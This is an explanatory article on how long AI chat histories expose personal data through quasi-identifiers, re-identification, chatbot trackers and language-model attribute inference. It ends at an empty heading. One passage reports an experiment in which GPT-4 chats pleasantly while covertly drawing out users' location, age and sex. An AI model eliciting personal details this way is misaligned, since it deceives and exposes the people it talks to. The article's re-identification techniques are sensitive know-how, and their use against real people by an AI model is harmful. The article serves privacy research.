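# How long chat histories reveal personal data without explicit identifiers

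## What a chat history is, who can read it, and what counts as identifying

A chat history is everything one user has typed to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whether in one conversation or across hundreds. Most of it is mundane. A user might ask for a packed lunch that a seven-year-old will eat, a polite way to swap a Thursday night shift, and the cheapest parking near a particular tram stop. None of these messages contains a name, but together they describe someone who has a young child, works nights and commutes through a known place. From a year of such messages, a human or machine reader can often guess the writer's age, home town or state of health, and can sometimes identify the writer.

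Real chat histories are long. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The raw data contained 1.24 million messages, roughly a thousand per person on average. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

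### Identifiers, attributes and names

A *direct identifier* is a detail that names or reaches one person by itself, such as a full name, an email address or a passport number. A CV pasted into a chat for editing usually contains several. A *quasi-identifier* fits many people and helps to single one out only when combined with other details. "I'm on nights at the hospital until Friday" is true of many nurses, but fewer of them also have twins, and fewer still have twins and keep bees, so a handful of such details can be enough to identify someone.

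*PII*, personally identifiable information, is a more troublesome term because it has a wide meaning and a narrow one. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the US government's wide definition, which covers information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, "either alone or when combined with other information" linkable to that person. Under this definition, the night shift is PII. NIST's glossary page *Identifying Information* lists a narrower definition alongside it, with name, address, phone number and identification number as examples. Detection software needs a list like this, so in practice PII means whatever is on the list, and the message about the night shift is not flagged. Garfinkel and colleagues concede that "all information is potentially identifying information", which is probably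 right but doesn't help anyone decide what to put on the list.

*Attribute inference* means working out a fact that a person did not state. For example, a user asks how to cope with hot flushes in an open-plan office, and a reader concludes that the user is a woman of about fifty. *Re-identification* means linking a record without direct identifiers to a particular named person. For example, a user mentions being the only vet in a small harbour town, and a reader finds the vet's name on the clinic's staff page. That page is *auxiliary information*, which is outside data that a reader can match against a history. The *anonymity set* is the group of people who fit everything the reader knows about the user, which in the vet's case is one person.

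Garfinkel and colleagues describe the same technique applied to hospital data. If a table of test results omits names but keeps room numbers and times, anyone with a second table of rooms, times and names can restore them. Because the publisher of the first table cannot know whether the second exists, Garfinkel and colleagues advise against using the word "anonymization" at all.

Inferring an attribute is different from identifying a person. An employer who already knows who wrote the messages may learn from them that the writer is pregnant. A stranger may also learn of the pregnancy without ever finding out the writer's name. Statisticians who publish official data have long distinguished identity disclosure from attribute disclosure. They also use a third category, inferential disclosure, for data that only make a guess about someone more accurate. Much of what a language model can extract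 from a chat history falls into this third category.

### The AOL search logs

The best-known failure of name removal came in August 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT, when the internet company AOL put three months of search queries by 650,000 users online. A random number replaced each account name, according to *AOL's Massive Data Leak*, a campaign page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Each user's number stayed the same across queries, so researchers could follow a person's searches over time, and so could anyone trying to identify that person. This kind of consistent substitution is called *pseudonymisation*. Usually somebody keeps a key that reverses it, but Garfinkel and colleagues warn that the substitutes often make it easier to re-identify people in other ways.

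AOL user 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people surnamed Arnold, and for homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County. New York Times reporters checked these clues against phone listings and identified Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised the searches when a reporter read some of them to her. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006) quotes the article and reports that Tom Zeller, one of its writers, said she was easy to find. Fox News reported that The Washington Post traced a second searcher, a 55-year-old in Colorado. AOL took the file down, but copies had already spread. AOL said it could not notify the people affected because it had scrambled their IDs, according to MediaPost's *Search Snafu Triggers Complaint With FTC*.

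The case proves a little less than people tend to conclude from it. Arnold had typed her own surname into the search box, so the text still contained something close to a direct identifier after AOL removed the account name. AOL acknowledged that queries might contain names and credit card numbers. Chat histories raise the harder question of whether a long record still identifies its writer once the names in the text are also removed.

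### Reading a history and remembering one

Much of the technical research has studied a different risk, *memorisation*. Language models retain parts of the text they trained on, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains, and someone with the right prompt may be able to extract a passage. For example, a phone number from an old web page might appear in a stranger's chat years later. Inference at the time of use doesn't require memorisation, because the model draws conclusions from the chat history in its input. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two risks and classifies attribute inference as mainly reasoning from context.

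*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade. It concluded that memorisation gets disproportionate attention while the most pressing harms have other sources.

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that chatbots offer for keeping a user's conversations out of training. This control affects memorisation but not inference, because a model can still read a history it never trained on and infer personal details from it.

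### Why each message brings the earlier ones along

A language model does not itself retain earlier requests. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot therefore sends the provider's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message to the model on the provider's servers. As long as the conversation fits within the model's input limit, anyone who obtains the latest request has the whole conversation up to that point.

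Information can carry over into a new chat because many assistants now have *persistent memory*, meaning that they store notes or past chats and consult them in later sessions. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish saved memories, which the user has asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's system infers from past chats. The model receives both along with the user's new message. A diagnosis mentioned in March can therefore reach the model in October with a question about travel insurance. Temporary or private chats don't use old memories or store new ones.

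### Who holds a history

Readers of a chat history differ in how much of it they get and whether a name comes with it. The provider gets all of it, plus the email address on the account, so it doesn't need to re-identify anyone. It can also infer users' attributes from their messages, and it has a growing commercial reason to do so. In early 2026 OpenAI ran an advertising pilot with the ad company Criteo for free users of ChatGPT in the United States, according to a Reuters report cited by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. An advertiser in such an arrangement may never see a message, because it only needs to reach the people the provider has sorted into the right group.

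The company that offers a chatbot sometimes doesn't run the model behind it. Services such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through one interface and forward each query to whoever hosts the model. The host receives everything in the query, including any names the user typed, but perhaps no account details. It can still infer the user's attributes from the text, and it can find the user's name if the text contains it or can be matched to outside data.

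Courts are another kind of reader. Zaman and Garimella mention logs that companies retain under court order, and a court that can order this may also be able to order companies to hand over account details. Chats can also be stolen. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) mentions a report of malicious browser extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. Such an extension can read what is on the user's screen, which may well include the account name.

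### What the trackers receive

A tracker is a script from an outside company that a website embeds to count visitors or measure advertising. Between 6 and 20 May 2026, Bekos and colleagues audited 42 chatbot sites to see what data trackers collect there. Of these sites, 25 were general-purpose and 17 were built for health, legal or educational questions. On the typical general-purpose site, they opened a free account, asked about the weather in a city, asked in a second chat for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods, and clicked back and forth between the two chats while recording everything the browser sent out. They asked each specialised site one bland question and one sensitive one, for example about immigration status. They then searched the outgoing traffic for their prompts and the titles the chatbots had given the conversations.

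Bekos and colleagues found that 21 of the 42 sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent prompts verbatim. Much of this looks like an accident of web design. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page, titled with a five- or six-word summary of what the user asked. Tracking scripts have always collected page titles, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's site, so they collect these summaries too. You.com also put the whole prompt in the page's address, where any script could pick it up.

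Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked a title or a prompt. More seriously, 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes as a hash (a fixed code that a company holding the same address can match). In eight cases, one company received both the conversation and the address. In six of those, the researchers could see how to link the two, either because they were sent in the same request or because they shared an identifier.

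ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers wrote to it, so the count was already out of date when it was published. The team worked from one location in the eastern United States and accepted every cookie request, so a European user who refuses cookies might see less leakage. The test also used only two prompts, far fewer than a person would send over months of use. However, the cookies sent with the leaked titles would let a tracker link successive conversations into a single profile.

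Oliveira and colleagues tested nine chat services on the web and eight of the nine as Android apps, varying cookie consent, subscription tier and sharing settings. Every service included at least one outside advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in all. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots. Several providers left conversation links open to anyone who had them, so a tracker with such a link could fetch the whole conversation. LeakyLM, a disclosure page from the same institute, IMDEA Networks, lists guest users' Grok chats as always public. It also states that the researchers had no evidence of any tracker reading a conversation.

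Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and found that 17 shared information with a third party. That rate is higher than the half of 42 largely because it counts information of any kind. Fifteen shared conversation addresses or identifiers. Three sent both the prompt and readable parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay what a visitor saw. Kimi sent the prompt to Google's advertising services in its page title, and Claude and Manus sent keywords from the prompt to Intercom, a customer-support service, in theirs. Private modes reduced the sharing substantially.

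A tracker often has a user's name or a long-lived cookie, but only the titles of their chats. It can still infer a good deal from a year of titles, and it may never have to re-identify anyone.

Researchers, by contrast, usually get the full text after someone has removed the names, places and explicit identifiers, on the assumption, as Zaman and Garimella put it, that the remainder is safe to hold and share. Some of these collections become public datasets, which anyone can download and study for as long as they like. These readers can infer attributes from every line, but they have no account record, so they need auxiliary information to link the text to a name. The difficulty depends on how many people still fit the description.

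## How separate details narrow down to one person

Each detail in a chat history shrinks the writer's anonymity set, the group of people who could be the writer, by ruling out those it doesn't fit. If a reader has no reason to favor any of the k people left, a guess is right one time in k. A guess among 1,000 people is nearly worthless, but a guess among three is right a third of the time, and the reader could perhaps identify the writer with a couple of phone calls.

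### Counting in bits

If one person in 100 fits one detail and one in 50 fits another, then one in 5,000 fits both if the details are independent. Researchers often measure details in bits, because logarithms turn this multiplication of fractions into addition. A detail true of a fraction p of the population carries log₂(1/p) bits, and each bit halves the anonymity set, the group of people who fit all the known details. A detail true of one person in 100 carries about 6.6 bits. Singling out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, because a million halved 20 times is roughly one. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) measures remaining anonymity on the same scale, so a person in a set of k people has log₂(k) bits of anonymity.

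This example and its numbers are invented. A chatbot user lives in a region of 1,000,000 people. In January, the user asks how to sleep after night shifts at the hospital. In March, they ask whether a monthly ferry pass is worth buying for the commute. In June, they ask whether school-age twins should be in the same class, and in September, they ask how to arrange a march for a brass band. The table shows how many people are likely to fit the details so far after each chat, first if the details are unrelated and then if one in five of the hospital's night staff take the ferry.

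| Detail | Share of the region | Bits | Expected number who fit, details unrelated | Expected number who fit, 1 in 5 night staff on the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital night shifts | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ferry commute | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 200 | 2,000 |
| School-age twins | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 20 |
| Brass band | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

An expected count of 0.004 people means that if the four details fell on people at random, only about one such region in 250 would contain anyone with all four. This region does contain the writer, so the remaining question is whether anyone else there also fits. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the probability that no one else does as (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a random person fits every detail and n is the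 population. That probability is about 14% after three chats and rises to 99.6% once the brass band is mentioned.

The last column of the table allows for the fact that real details are usually related. If the hospital is across the water, its night staff will take the ferry far more often than other people, and a reader who already knows about the hospital learns only 2.3 bits from the ferry pass instead of 5.6. The final count is ten times higher, but the writer still has a 96% probability of being alone in the set. Ignoring the connection matters more after the third chat, when a reader who does so expects 2 people and the true figure is 20. Related details can also make the set smaller. If no ferry ran when night shifts start and end, hardly anyone would fit both details.

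Zheng and colleagues found that language models sometimes treat related details as independent. In one case, a user had written that she was autistic and had social anxiety. To estimate how many people fit her description, OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied by 10%, its figure for social anxiety in general. The figure among autistic people is about 50%, so the estimate was five times too small. Ignoring such connections caused about a quarter of the errors that o3-mini and GPT-4o made when they reasoned step by step without further structure.

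A set of details can fit only one person without revealing that person's name. No public register records which of the region's ferry commuters have twins and a trombone, so a stranger needs auxiliary information to get from the history to a name. That might be the band's website and a local newspaper's photograph of the twins, just as reporters needed phone listings to find Thelma Arnold in AOL's search logs. A colleague on the same ward might recognize the writer from the twins and the band alone. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that k = 1 in their estimates means that someone who knows the relevant circumstances could pick out the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

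### Weighing clues with Bayes' rule

Suppose the reader does find the band's website, and one of the trombonists looks promising. Bayes' rule shows how far each message should raise the reader's confidence that she is the writer. Let H be the claim that she is, and E a new message. The rule states that P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). The same equation holds for the opposite claim, and dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

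P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the message is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Before the reader sees any messages, the odds that any one resident wrote them are 1 to 999,999. If the trombonist fits all four details, and the details are unrelated, the messages multiply those odds by 100, 50, 100 and 500, giving about 250 to 1, or 99.6%, which matches the earlier calculation. With the ferry connection, the odds are 25 to 1. These odds assume that the reader's facts about her are right. If the newspaper photograph might show her sister's twins, the likelihood ratio for the twins is smaller, and if she has no children, the reader can rule her out.

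The same rule covers attribute inference, where the clues are usually weaker. Suppose one user in ten has diabetes, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A user asks about the carbohydrates in rice, later about numb feet, and later still about how often to have an eye test. If someone with diabetes is three times as likely to ask each question (again an invented figure), the probability rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. Any one of the questions alone would raise it only to 25%. Each likelihood ratio must take account of the earlier messages, however. A second question about rice the next day would add almost nothing, because people who ask once often ask again, whether or not they have diabetes.

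### When each message alone reveals nothing

Bayes' rule deals with one history at a time. To describe what messages reveal on average, information theory uses *entropy*, written H(A), which is the reader's uncertainty about an attribute A in bits. (This H has nothing to do with the claim H above.) The *mutual information* between the attribute and a message is the average drop in that uncertainty when the reader sees the message: I(A; M₁) = H(A) − H(A | M₁). For two messages, subtracting and adding back the uncertainty after the first one splits the total in two:

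I(A; M₁, M₂) = [H(A) − H(A | M₁)] + [H(A | M₁) − H(A | M₁, M₂)] = I(A; M₁) + I(A; M₂ | M₁)

Repeating the step for a whole history gives the chain rule for mutual information:

I(A; M₁, …, Mₙ) = I(A; M₁) + I(A; M₂ | M₁) + … + I(A; Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)

No term can be negative, so on average a longer history never leaves a reader knowing less, although a particular message can mislead. The condition after the vertical bar matters because what a message adds depends on what came before it. A message can add less than it reveals alone, as with the second question about rice, or it can add more.

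In an extreme case, a small clinic runs an antenatal session and a physiotherapy session, and half of its patients attend each one. The sessions swap days every week, and the timetable is on the clinic's door.

| | Odd weeks | Even weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Antenatal | Physiotherapy |
| Thursday | Physiotherapy | Antenatal |

A clinic, in this example, runs two sessions a week on different days. The antenatal session is on Tuesday in odd weeks, and the two sessions swap days in even weeks. A reader knows this schedule and knows that the user goes to the clinic. In one chat the user mentions that the appointment is on a Tuesday, without saying which week. If odd and even weeks are equally likely, the message gives no information about which session the user attends. In another chat the user says that the appointment is in the week of the harvest fair, which is an odd week. That message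 alone also gives no information about the session. Together, the two chats show that the user attends the antenatal session, which is one full bit of information. Someone who checked each message separately for signs of pregnancy would have been right to pass both.

### Postcode, sex and date of birth

The best-known study of how separate details combine to identify a person is Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). Using summary tables from the 1990 US census, Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth that nobody else shared. The estimate fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

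Most states collected records of hospital stays that left out names but included postcode, sex and date of birth, and many gave copies to researchers or companies. Sweeney, a computer scientist, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had the same three facts next to each voter's name and address. The city's five postcodes, two sexes and a century of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, far more than its 54,805 voters. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* recounts that she found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state, by matching hospital records to voters in this way.

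Sweeney's 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63.3% for the 2000 census. Golle could not fully explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He suggested that the way the 1990 census tabulated postcodes might be part of the reason.

Sweeney's counting rule seems to explain another part of the difference between her estimate and Golle's. She divided each postcode's residents into age bands and counted the possible combinations of birth date and sex in each band. For ages 19 to 24, there are 4,380. If a band had no more people than combinations, she counted everyone in it as likely to be unique. But if 4,000 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them have a combination to themselves. The rule also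 errs in the other direction, because it counts nobody as unique in a band just above the threshold, but these errors don't necessarily cancel out. Golle instead assumed that births are spread evenly over the year and calculated how many people would be the only one in their postcode with their age, sex and birthday.

Both figures are high mostly because the exact date of birth is known. Golle found that postcode, sex and only the year of birth single out 0.2% of Americans, and that the typical person under 50 is in a group of about 200 people who share those details. Few people type their date of birth into a chatbot, but a user who writes "I turn 40 today" in a timestamped message has given it in full.

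Sweeney later tested how often a unique combination leads to a name. Of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had posted their DNA data online, about 579 had given their postcode, sex and date of birth. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), her team named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of these names were correct, counting nicknames as matches. Even with the three best-studied quasi-identifiers and public records to match them against, more than half of the volunteers who gave all three stayed unnamed.

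### Film ratings and phone locations

A chat history is more like a list of films someone has watched than a census form. It has hundreds of small entries, most of them dull and a few very unusual. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but kept the dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

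Their method gives every record in the dataset a score for how well it matches what the attacker knows. An obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster, because fewer people have rated it. The attacker then accepts the best match only if its score is much higher than the second best. This makes the attack tolerant of mistakes, and it can also report that the person isn't in the data.

The attack singled out 99% of records using eight ratings, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Finding one record among 480,189 takes 19 bits of information with no outside knowledge, and those two ratings left only about 3 bits to find. Without dates, an attacker who knew six films outside the 500 most popular and had two others wrong could still single out 84% of subscribers.

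These percentages measure how often a few facts lead to one record when researchers take the facts from the record itself. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried real outside information, using the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found convincing matches for two. Nobody confirmed the matches, but in the stronger one the best candidate scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up. From the ratings in one of the matched records, they could guess the person's politics and religious views. They called this a proof of concept and drew no conclusion about how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

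An attacker can also work in the opposite direction from the brass band example, starting with a named person and a few facts, perhaps from a conversation at work, and looking for that person's record to read the rest of it. Anyone who has downloaded a collection of chat histories could try this on a colleague or an ex-husband.

Phone locations gave a similar result. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) found that four points were enough to single out 95% of people in 15 months of records from 1.5 million users. Each point was an hour and the phone mast nearest to the user, which is no more precise than "I'm at the ferry terminal" in a message sent at seven in the morning. The figure varies with the data. In Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus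 Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerns dataset size, because a person who is unique among a million phone users may have a double among 20 million. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly that size. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, showed that his method assumes everyone is either unique or has exactly one perfect double, which gives the lowest possible estimate. They tested the method on real data from 200,000 people, where two points singled out 86% of them. It predicted that this share would fall to 30% among a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

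Four location points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million, according to their own model. That figure is extrapolated from one million people, and the lower bound they could prove is only 22%. When they varied the model's assumptions, the figure for 20 million people fell as low as 43%. Even so, El Emam's 1% seems untenable for location data.

A method that identifies people accurately in a small test can fail in a larger group. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their formula forecasts 21% in a group of 10,000. They note that matching by location has remained accurate in large populations while matching by writing style has not, although language models can now also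 match people by what they write about.

Another objection is that published datasets are incomplete. Rocher and colleagues (2019) give the hypothetical example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee called John Doe, including his breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer can reply that the record might belong to one of the other 99,000 customers, or to somebody else who also matches. Statisticians who defend such releases call this plausible deniability.

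Rocher and colleagues answered by estimating the probability that a match is correct. Their model uses the incomplete data to learn how common each value is and how the columns are correlated, then applies the formula given earlier to estimate whether anyone else in the full population would match. Of the people in US census data whom the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not. They also found that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, a figure they extend to all Americans in their abstract.

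The model estimates that Governor Weld's postcode, sex and date of birth had only a 58% chance of being unique to him, which gave Sweeney's match a 77% chance of being right. If the hospital record had also included his number of children, which was five, the match's chance of being right would have risen to 99.8%. A person can sometimes plausibly deny a match based on three facts, but not once a few more are known.

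The critics' best evidence comes from carefully de-identified data. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes the preparation of insurance claims from 113,000 patients for a public contest. After the publishers made the values less precise and removed some patients' claims, one simulated attack correctly re-identified 0.84% of patients. Matching the data against California's voter list was expected to identify 0.0005%, or less than one person. This worked because the data was in a table, so the publishers could decide which columns to make less precise.

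### k-anonymity, and why free text resists it

The standard way to obscure identities in a table is to make it *k-anonymous*, which means that each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Nobody can then use those details to narrow a search to fewer than k records. The publisher decides which columns an outsider could know, then makes their values less precise (an age becomes a ten-year band, a postcode loses its last digits) or deletes values until every combination occurs at least k times.

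This guarantee can fail even in a table. If all five people in a group have the same diagnosis, a neighbour who knows that someone is in the group learns that person's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs. The publisher also has to predict what outsiders know, which the later method of differential privacy does not require. Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that no such prediction is possible for the Netflix data. A colleague might remember any film, so every column is potentially a quasi-identifier, and almost no two subscribers have similar rows.

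Unlike a table, a chat history has no columns. To make the invented night worker 5-anonymous, a publisher would need four other histories that mention hospital nights, a ferry, twins and a brass band, or would have to make those details vaguer until four other histories matched. Someone would first have to notice that the question about a march was personal information. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, collected 166 real chatbot queries in which people disclosed something about themselves, and a good PII detector found nothing in some of them.

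Researchers have therefore tried to estimate k for a text instead of enforcing it. Zheng and colleagues' system, BRANCH, uses a language model to pick out the personal details and put them in an order that suits the available statistics. The model then identifies which details depend on which, estimates a share of the population for each, and multiplies. For the night worker, it would start with the number of people in the region who work hospital night shifts, then estimate what share of *those* people take the ferry. This way, it can avoid the mistake about social anxiety.

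Zheng and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts and 40 real chatbot conversations, for which human annotators had worked out k by hand. With o3-mini, a model from January 2025, the estimate was within a factor of five of the annotators' figure 73% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish ten matching people from 10,000, but not three from one.

Li and colleagues built a version that needs less computation because it treats more of the details as independent. They point out that this tends to make k too small, which errs on the side of caution. More seriously, as they acknowledge, nobody has checked its estimates against real population statistics. When it has too little information to estimate a population, it assumes 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. A detail too obscure for any statistic could therefore make the writer look safe, even though it may be the most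 identifying one in the message. Both teams worked with single posts, conversations or opening messages, so neither measured how k shrinks over months of chats.

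## Inferring age, sex, place and other attributes from a whole history

Someone with a chat history can paste the messages into a language model and ask it the writer's age. This kind of attribute inference doesn't require population statistics, Bayes' rule or outside data about the writer, because the model has already learned how people of different ages, jobs and countries tend to live and write. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often such guesses are right, and a few have tested whether a longer history makes them more accurate.

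### From clues to a guess

The clues are what people write about, how they phrase it, which language they use and when they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the study that started this line of research, gives the example of a Reddit comment about waiting at a nasty junction to make a hook turn. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in the first year of primary school was probably born around 1963. A student who mentions "obligatory RS" between a Swiss school-leaving exam and university is probably a man, because RS is military recruit school and Switzerland conscripts only men. Wording alone can be enough. A complaint about who deserves a seat points to Singapore if its sentences end in "la" and "leh". The researchers wrote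 these examples themselves, modelled on real comments, to protect the people concerned.

A reader with timestamps, such as the chatbot's provider, can also draw inferences from a user's routine. Someone who is active every day between midnight and 8 a.m. London time either works nights in London or lives in another time zone.

A reader needs background knowledge to use these clues, such as what a hook turn is. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4's background knowledge separately by giving it rows of US census data about immigrants in New York instead of prose. It used details such as area, occupation and citizenship to predict sex, income and place of birth, and did almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 such rows.

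In this invented example, guesses about a user change as messages arrive. The user asks what to give their daughter's Year 6 teacher as a leaving present. England, Wales, Australia and New Zealand all have a Year 6, for children of about ten or eleven, so these countries are the first candidates. Parents of children that age are often about forty. A February message about half-term makes Australia and New Zealand unlikely, because their school year has only just begun. A question about the SATs in May points to England, where children take these tests in Year 6. Then the user mentions giving birth to this daughter at nineteen, which makes her about thirty, although no message states her current age.

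A language model reads the text in its input and produces a likely answer, normally without keeping a list of candidates and their odds. It can also be prompted to explain its reasoning first or to rank several guesses. An attacker can update the answer by giving the model the whole history again each time it grows, or by having the model keep a short profile and revise it with each new batch of messages. An assistant with persistent memory already stores something like this profile. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a model infers 24 attributes from summaries of past sessions alone.

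### The first measurements, on Reddit

Computer scientists had studied author profiling, or inferring facts about writers from their texts, for well over a decade before 2023. They usually trained a separate classifier for each attribute, so they needed many texts by people whose age or sex they already knew. Staab and colleagues showed that a general-purpose model could infer such attributes without this training. When they gave GPT-4 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people, it got the author's sex right about 90% of the time. The best specialised system in a 2018 contest had scored 82% on a different sample of the same kind.

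The main test used 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Reddit doesn't publish its users' ages or incomes, so the researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and noted whatever they could work out about eight attributes. They rated each label for certainty and difficulty. Nine language models then read the comments and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute. Unlike the models, the researchers had seen which forums the comments came from, such as one about Houston.

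GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The first guess matched most often for sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), followed by location (86.2%) and age (78.3%, counting guesses within five years as matches). It matched least often for occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). Larger models did better, with the match rate rising from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 did the work 240 times faster than a human reader and at a hundredth of the cost.

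The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when those readers had found something, not the chance that a model can work out any given fact about any given person. Staab and colleagues scored the models only on the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). They did not ask the Reddit users whether the labels or the models' guesses were right.

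The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool from Microsoft, set to remove places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 points where people had more or less stated the fact, but by only 8 points for the hardest inferences. The tool leaves in indirect clues, such as a mention of a hook turn or the use of "leh".

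A chatbot can also draw out personal details by asking questions. In 224 simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 chat pleasantly while trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot got 59% of them right.

These profiles provide little evidence about how inference changes as a history grows. They averaged 11 comments, and none exceeded about 3,000 tokens, or a little over 2,000 words. Staab and colleagues also did not vary how much of a profile the models could read.

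### A thousand donated ChatGPT histories

The 1,057 ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected are a better test because they are long and real, and their owners supplied the correct answers. The researchers compared the guesses of Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, with the users' survey answers on age and country and with the recruitment platform's records of gender, which allowed only male and female. The model was released in December 2024, so newer ones may well infer more.

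They first used it to measure what people disclose outright. Of the 34.5% of messages it flagged as containing personal information, a quarter concerned jobs and education, 19% habits and lifestyle, 12% moods and personality, and 11% location and travel. Only 1.5% stated an age and 0.3% a gender. The disclosures were spread almost evenly over time, with 52% in the first half of the average history. The count is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly say otherwise. Someone who asks about a character's divorce for a short story might count as disclosing a divorce.

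Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which users identified themselves. Their filter caught statements of age ("25 years old"), gender or family role ("I'm a single dad"), and religion or background ("As an Indian"). They gave the remaining messages to the same model, which guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country. The model could name any country in the world, which is harder than picking one of four options.

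The results are scored by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, F1 combines *precision* (the share of the model's guesses for that class that are right) with *recall* (the share of the class's members that the model finds). The class scores are then averaged, weighted by class size. The two baselines are a method that always predicts the largest class and a conventional classifier trained on word counts, writing style and topics.

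| | Largest class | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country score looks the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. The filter's instructions don't mention where people live, so a request for flats to rent in Lagos would probably have passed. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, such as people and places, but their methods section describes entity detection only as part of the disclosure audit. If city names stayed in the text, the model could sometimes have identified the country directly from them. Language is also a strong clue, since the users came from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and anyone in that group who writes in Portuguese is almost certainly from Brazil. The result shows that this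 filter doesn't hide a user's country, but not how well a model would do without place names or how well it could distinguish Brazil from Portugal.

This objection applies less to the gender score, but that score is also more modest. The model was correct for 76% of users, while answering "male" every time would have been correct for 66%. For age, the language model barely beat the conventional classifier. It placed 52% of users in the right one of four brackets, compared with 40% for always choosing 25 to 34.

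### How much history the model needed

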